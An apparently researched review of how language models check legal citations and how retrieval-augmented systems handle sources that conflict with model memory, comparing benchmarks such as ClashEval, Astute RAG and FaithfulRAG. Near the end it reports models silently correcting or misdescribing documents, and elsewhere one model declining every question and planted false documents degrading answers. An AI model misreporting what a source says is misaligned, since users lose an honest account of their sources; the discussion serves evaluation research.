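By these averages, most of the models did no better than a program that always answers "limited or distinguished" without reading the case. Such a program would have an average error of between 0.42 and 0.51, assuming the score uses the closest acceptable label, because that answer is in the middle of the scale and is usually right. The measure also gives the same penalty for overstating the damage to a precedent as for understating it. A useful score would penalise understating more, because it can lose a lawyer an argument in court, while overstating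 only adds some reading time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of the 30 pairs in which the earlier case was no longer valid, and wrongly labelled 4 others as invalid. With the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini found 4 of the 36 cases marked "criticized" and none of the 9 marked "questioned". Many of these misses may be defensible, because lawyers themselves disagree about those two labels.

One error had little to do with the choice of label. The model concluded that a court had limited *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had treated the precedent neutrally and rejected only a party's overbroad reading of it. A medical system could make the same mistake if it took a review's criticism of how newspapers reported a trial as criticism of the trial itself.

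The paper is inconsistent about whether the models received only the relevant paragraphs or the complete later decision. With the complete decision, the models would also have had to find the relevant passage, which may be harder than interpreting it.

### Recognising an overruling

An overruling is the most serious treatment and often the most explicit, so it should be the easiest to recognise. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 examples from the US Supreme Court, in all of which a majority stated expressly that it was overruling an earlier decision. Models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and three kinds of question:

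1. Which case or cases did this decision overrule?
2. Did this decision overrule case B? (The answer is always yes.)
3. Did case B overrule this decision? (The answer is always no, because B is older.)

| Model | Names every overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |

The third question is easy to answer from the dates alone. On the second, GPT-5 seems much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wrongly denied the overruling 55 times, compared with 5 for Gemini. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, and GPT-5 did so only 3 times. Gemini's answers would be less helpful to a lawyer but much safer, since "unknown" gives the lawyer a reason to read the decision, while a wrong "no" discourages it. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on this question, so it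 doesn't measure false alarms.

GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82.5% of the decisions since 1954 but only 35.3% of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell much less, from 74.7% to 64.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training data that contains mostly modern legal writing. But the oldest group has only 17 decisions, of which GPT-5 got 6 right. Models may also remember famous modern overrulings without the text. The study did not ask the same questions without the decision, which would have shown how much memory contributed.

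The Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation that runs CourtListener, gave its models much less text. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (May 2025) describes tests on about 1,000 Supreme Court citations, including 149 overruled opinions. Software located each mention of the earlier case and sent the model the six sentences before and after it. The input also specified whether the text came from a majority opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, which matters because a dissent can't overrule an earlier case.

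Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that found more than 90% of the overruled opinions and had an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of overruled opinions found with the share of flags that were correct. Only Mistral Large was correct in more than 80% of the cases it flagged, so at least a fifth of Claude's flags were false. Both models are old, and current ones could probably do better. The result suggests that locating the relevant sentences first is a good design, although the two studies asked different questions and can't be compared directly.

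The share of false flags would be higher in real use, because about 15% of the cases in Gao's sample had been overruled, far more than in ordinary case law. If a checker flags 90% of overruled cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 76% of its flags would be correct in a sample like Gao's. If only 1% of cases were overruled, 15% of its flags would be correct.

### How often models cite overruled cases

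Those tests measure whether models can recognise bad law, but a 2026 study by Swidey, of the US company Third Wave Systems, examined how often models cite it. Four models answered the same legal questions and gave 805 citations, of which 441 matched a decision in CourtListener. Models from two other families then read later decisions that cited each case and looked for negative treatment.

They classified 30 of the 441 citations (6.8%) as pointing to overruled, abrogated, vacated or "otherwise negatively treated" authority, and disagreed about another 17. The four models' rates ranged from 5.8% to 7.9%. Anthropic's more capable Opus 4.7, tested separately, had a rate of 6.1% and invented only 0.5% of its citations. Swidey concludes that greater capability reduces the risk without eliminating it, but at least one of the standard models had a lower rate than Opus 4.7.

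The checking method found 62 of 64 Supreme Court cases known to be overruled, so it rarely misses an overruling of that kind. But the test set had no valid cases, so it can't show how often the method raises a false alarm. If the method wrongly flagged 5% of sound citations, those errors alone would account for about 20 of the 30 flagged citations. A lawyer may also still be able to cite some cases that were "otherwise negatively treated" or that a later court overruled on a different point.

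So 6% to 7% is a rough estimate of how many citations need a closer look, not of how many are wrong. These citations still deserve attention because they pass every other check. The case exists, the name is right and the page may fully support the claim.

### From law to other fields

If a citation gives the wrong page, a lawyer corrects the page number. If a later court has overruled the point, the lawyer needs another authority, and if the case concerns different facts, a narrower claim may be enough. A yes-or-no score for whether the original decision supports the claim would be "no" for the wrong page and possibly "yes" for the overruled point. The score would also depend on how much of the decision the evaluator receives, since a citation can name the right decision but the wrong page.

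Models probably also struggle with wrong pages in other long documents, such as clinical guidelines and company reports. There too, a model can recognise the topic without checking the statement, and earlier tests found that general judges also struggle with on-topic passages. The exact rates probably differ, because many RAG systems cite passages of about 100 words, which have less room for unrelated discussion than a page of a legal opinion. Lawyers also quote their sources often, so a text search catches errors that it would miss in fields where writers mostly paraphrase.

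Results on famous cases are the least likely to transfer to a company's private files. A model's training data may include a Supreme Court opinion and many discussions of it, which can help the model recognise that the case was overruled but can also lead it to report words that aren't in the source. With no such memory of private files, the model might check them less accurately, or more accurately because it must rely on the text.

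Validity checks depend even more on the field. A court that overrules a decision usually names it, and a journal's retraction notice may be even easier to process because it is short and identifies a single article. But when a later clinical trial contradicts an earlier one, a model has to weigh the size and quality of both trials to judge whether the earlier result still stands. Accuracy at recognising that a case was overruled is not evidence that a model can do this.

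## Is more reliance on sources always better?

Legal citation works even though courts don't ask whether a lawyer learned a rule from the case cited for it. Knowing whether a RAG system drew an answer from its sources or its memory might also be unnecessary if its citations reliably supported its claims. Sources can also be wrong, and a model that relies on a false document will give a false answer even if it remembered the right one.

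### The case for checking only support

On one view, a citation only has to show readers where they can check a sentence. A judge who has read the cited page would gain nothing from knowing whether the lawyer reached the conclusion before finding the case. Similarly, a mathematical proof that came to someone in a dream is as good as one that took ten years of work.

Relying only on the source can make an answer less trustworthy. Suppose a model remembers a drug's maximum dose and then finds the same figure in a guideline. The guideline supports the model's memory, although the two aren't fully independent because the model may have trained on a copy of the guideline. A model that only copied the figure would repeat any misprint in the guideline.

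Checking whether a source supports an answer is also easier than testing whether the model relied on that source. Checking support means comparing the two texts and making one judgment, while testing reliance requires repeated runs or access to the model's weights, and is often inconclusive. A developer who can do only one should usually check support.

The comparison with lawyers leaves out the opposing side. In court, another lawyer looks for authority against the argument. No one does this for a model that settles on an answer and then searches the web for support, which it will often find. If each page has a 5% chance of supporting a particular false answer, independently of the others, a search through 20 pages has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95²⁰). A citation to that page would pass a check of whether the source supports the answer. It would help to have the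 system search for contrary evidence too, and this doesn't require testing whether it relies on its sources.

### What support alone misses

Suppose a hospital lowers a drug's maximum dose in its guideline from 20 mg to 10 mg. A model that answers from memory will still give 20 mg. A support check against the new guideline should reject the citation, but only if the judge detects the changed number. The entailment models tested by Abbas and colleagues often failed to do this. Even a perfect check would only show that the answer lacks support, whereas a model that relied on the guideline would have given the new dose.

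Wallat and colleagues' argument about readers who judge an answer by the credibility of its source is weaker than it looks. If a respected journal article supports a sentence, the journal's authority backs that sentence regardless of how the model produced it. The argument applies mainly to readers who never open the article and take the citation as a sign that the sentence came from it. For them, the model's reliance on the article makes the sentence more likely to match it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs testing, although early evidence suggests that misleading explanations can increase trust.

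Credibility is also hard to judge. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that even a system with flawless citations depends on trustworthy sources, and that readers have always judged web pages unevenly. A service can vouch for a collection it selected itself, but that collection won't cover every question.

Another reply is that nobody can reliably check whether sources support each of millions of answers. Automatic judges disagree widely, and many miss citations to the wrong page. Testing every answer for reliance would be even harder. A more practical approach is to build systems that take their answers from the documents, and to test a sample of those answers by editing the documents. If the answers nearly always change to match the edits, unchecked answers are more likely to match their sources.

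It is enough for a passage to support the answer when someone will read the passage before acting, as with a legal brief or a student's search for a reference. Reliance matters more when the documents are supposed to determine the answer and few people will check it, as with a hospital's dosing rules or a company's refund policy. It also matters for summaries. A summary of a witness statement shouldn't include details the model learned from news reports in training, even if they are true.

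### ClashEval

Documents that are supposed to determine an answer can still be wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models gave up a correct answer for a false one in a document. The models it tested are now old, but the test usefully includes both true and false documents, which many others don't. If all the documents were false, a model could get full marks by ignoring them.

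The 1,294 questions covered drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Wu and colleagues changed the answer in each document by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to about a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 30 mg when given the original document and to 45 mg when given an altered one, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It apparently followed the document only when the figure seemed plausible, which protected it from the absurd values but not from a dose that was 50% too high.

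The table shows how often each model took the document's answer when only one of the two answers was right.

| Model | Document wrong, own answer right | Document right, own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many false answers. A model can therefore resist false documents without becoming harder to correct. Many of the altered values in the false documents were absurd, so real errors may be harder to resist.

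Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer, measured by the probability they assigned to that answer without the document. For each 10-point increase in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the kind of question.

Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose between its answers with and without the document. They ranked its confidence in each answer against its usual confidence in that condition and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, counting only cases where the document or its own answer was right. But the rule also made GPT-4o keep a wrong answer despite a correct document about four times as often, and Llama 3 about nine times as often. Accuracy still rose overall because ClashEval has several false versions of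 each true document. The same rule could lower accuracy in a collection where the documents are usually right.

### Letting the model weigh its sources

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often retrieved documents are right when they conflict with a model's memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 1,000 questions with and without pages retrieved through Google Search, and the two answers conflicted in 19.2% of cases. In those conflicts, the answer with documents was right 52.6% of the time and the answer without them 47.4%, so always trusting the documents was only slightly better than always trusting memory.

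The method first has the model write a passage from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. The model then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups whose members agree, proposes an answer for each group, and picks the most reliable answer. For example, when asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote Zachary Levi from memory. Several retrieved pages named Jason Lee, and the model correctly chose Lee.

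Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of conflicts, or about 154 of the 192 conflicts per 1,000 questions. Always following the documents would get 101 right. This difference accounts for most of the overall gain, from 55.5% correct with ordinary RAG to 61.7% with Astute RAG. The method calls the model twice per question instead of once, but Wang and colleagues put the extra cost at less than 5%.

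The gain depends on a capable model. With Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion weights, Astute RAG scored 51.3%, while a simpler method that switches between answering with and without documents scored 51.2%. The labels that distinguish memory from retrieved text also contributed little. When Wang and colleagues removed them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.6%. Its answers probably depended mostly on what the passages stated and how many agreed, and less on where they came from.

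*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates the sources more explicitly. The system looks for contradictions between documents and treats each kind differently. If a 2010 guideline recommends 400 IU of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline recommends 600 to 800, it gives priority to the newer one and mentions the change. If the documents differ in opinion, it presents every view. For a plain factual contradiction, a language model scores each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and the system ranks the documents by a weighted total.

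The weights favour criteria on which the documents differ most, even though a criterion can separate documents sharply without showing which is true. On 200 factual conflicts, ConflictRAG still picked the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for equal weights and 78.3% for asking a language model to choose. Across three datasets, it answered 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more questions correctly than the best alternative. Part of this gain came from a judge that was biased towards ConflictRAG's annotated format, and a more cautious estimate is 3.1 to 3.7 points. Detecting the conflicts costs about $0.026 per question.

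When the documents contradict the model's closed-book answer, ConflictRAG always follows the documents. On questions like those in the Astute RAG tests, following them would be right only slightly more than half the time.

A document can also be right about one thing and wrong about another. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, therefore split documents into single claims and score each one:

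reliability = α · relevance to the question + (1 − α) · credibility

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The system then links the most reliable claims into a chain of reasoning. On HotpotQA, one planted false document cut the accuracy of ordinary RAG with Llama 3 8B from 49.9% to 19.3%. With ideal credibility scores, ReliableRAG reached 53.4% or 55.1%, depending on the version. When a language model assigned the scores, it reached only 40.3% or 32.3%. Simply leaving out documents with low scores gave 38.6%, so on this dataset the more elaborate method added at most 1.7 points in realistic conditions. It added 4 to 7 points on two others.

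The main difficulty is judging credibility, because the scoring model does this from memory. It checks whether the people and things in a claim exist and whether the stated relation between them is true. It would reject the claim that Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics because the claim contradicts its memory. But it has nothing to check a claim against if the claim concerns a new trial result or a private contract. A system that scores credibility this way may discard the new information that users wanted retrieval to supply.

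A retrieval system can use information about a document's publisher to decide which documents to favor. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source, so an official document can outrank a forum post even if the post matches the question slightly better. The test covered only cases where the document's metadata identifies a low-credibility source. The method doesn't protect against errors in trusted sources.

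### Following the source, being right and reporting honestly

Suppose someone asks when the *Titanic* sank. The retrieved page has a misprint and gives 1921, but the model remembers the correct year, 1912. It could answer in several ways:

| Answer | Where the model got the year | Follows the page? | Right? | Honest about its source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1921", citing the page | The page | Yes | No | Yes |
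| "1921, from memory" | The page | Yes | No | No |
| "1912", citing the page | Memory | No | Yes | No |
| "1912, from memory, but the page gives 1921" | Memory | No | Yes | Yes |

No answer can pass on all three counts, because the page is wrong. The last answer would probably help the user most, but it would fail a test of whether models follow their documents. If the page had correctly given 1912, whether the model copied or recalled the year would affect only the verdict on honesty.

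*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets, among others, in which passages contain wrong names in place of the right ones, and the model scores a point for giving the wrong name. Its method has the model write down what it remembers about the question, uses those facts to find the relevant parts of the document, and then has the model reason about any differences between its memory and the document. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on edited SQuAD passages from 69.5% to 86.3%, and on unedited ones from 95.2% to 96.6%. The method adds three steps before the model starts to answer.

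An analysis of earlier methods shows that following a document more closely doesn't guarantee reading it well. On edited SQuAD passages, a method called COIECD, which adjusts token probabilities as the model writes, cut the share of answers wrongly drawn from memory from 16.4% to 7.2%. But the share that gave the wrong item from the document rose from 7.1% to 20.2%.

In one worked example, the question is what happens when a planet starts to rotate faster. The document describes an invented planet whose gravity grew stronger, and FaithfulRAG answers that gravity will become stronger. In reality, faster rotation shortens the planet's days and slightly reduces the effective gravity at its equator. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for adopting retrieved claims without evaluating them, but a model that evaluated and rejected this claim would be marked wrong.

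Zhou and colleagues call the same behaviour harmful override when it replaces a correct answer the model already had. The same response can therefore raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another, even though both measure how the model handles conflicting documents. Astute RAG's tests reward the true answer, so its gains can't be compared with FaithfulRAG's. A model that relies entirely on its sources can also get no answers right, as when Fasolino's model declined every question that came with irrelevant passages.

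Tests should score whether a model honestly reports what a source says separately from whether its answer is true, because models can correct a source without telling the user. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests models on documents that make false or harmful claims. It reports that more capable models describe such documents less faithfully, and attributes this to the training that follows a model's initial training on text. A test that scores truth would count a silent correction as a success, even if a journalist had asked what a misleading pamphlet claims and received a summary that misrepresents it.

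How much a model should rely on its sources depends on the task. A summary should follow its document, while an answer to a medical question should be true. In both cases, the model should be honest about where the content came from. A benchmark should therefore specify which answer it scores as correct when the document is false, what the model is instructed to do, and how it scores an answer that points out the conflict between the document and the model's memory. It should also include true documents, as ClashEval does. If the benchmark scores honesty, it needs separate evidence of whether the model used the document or its memory.
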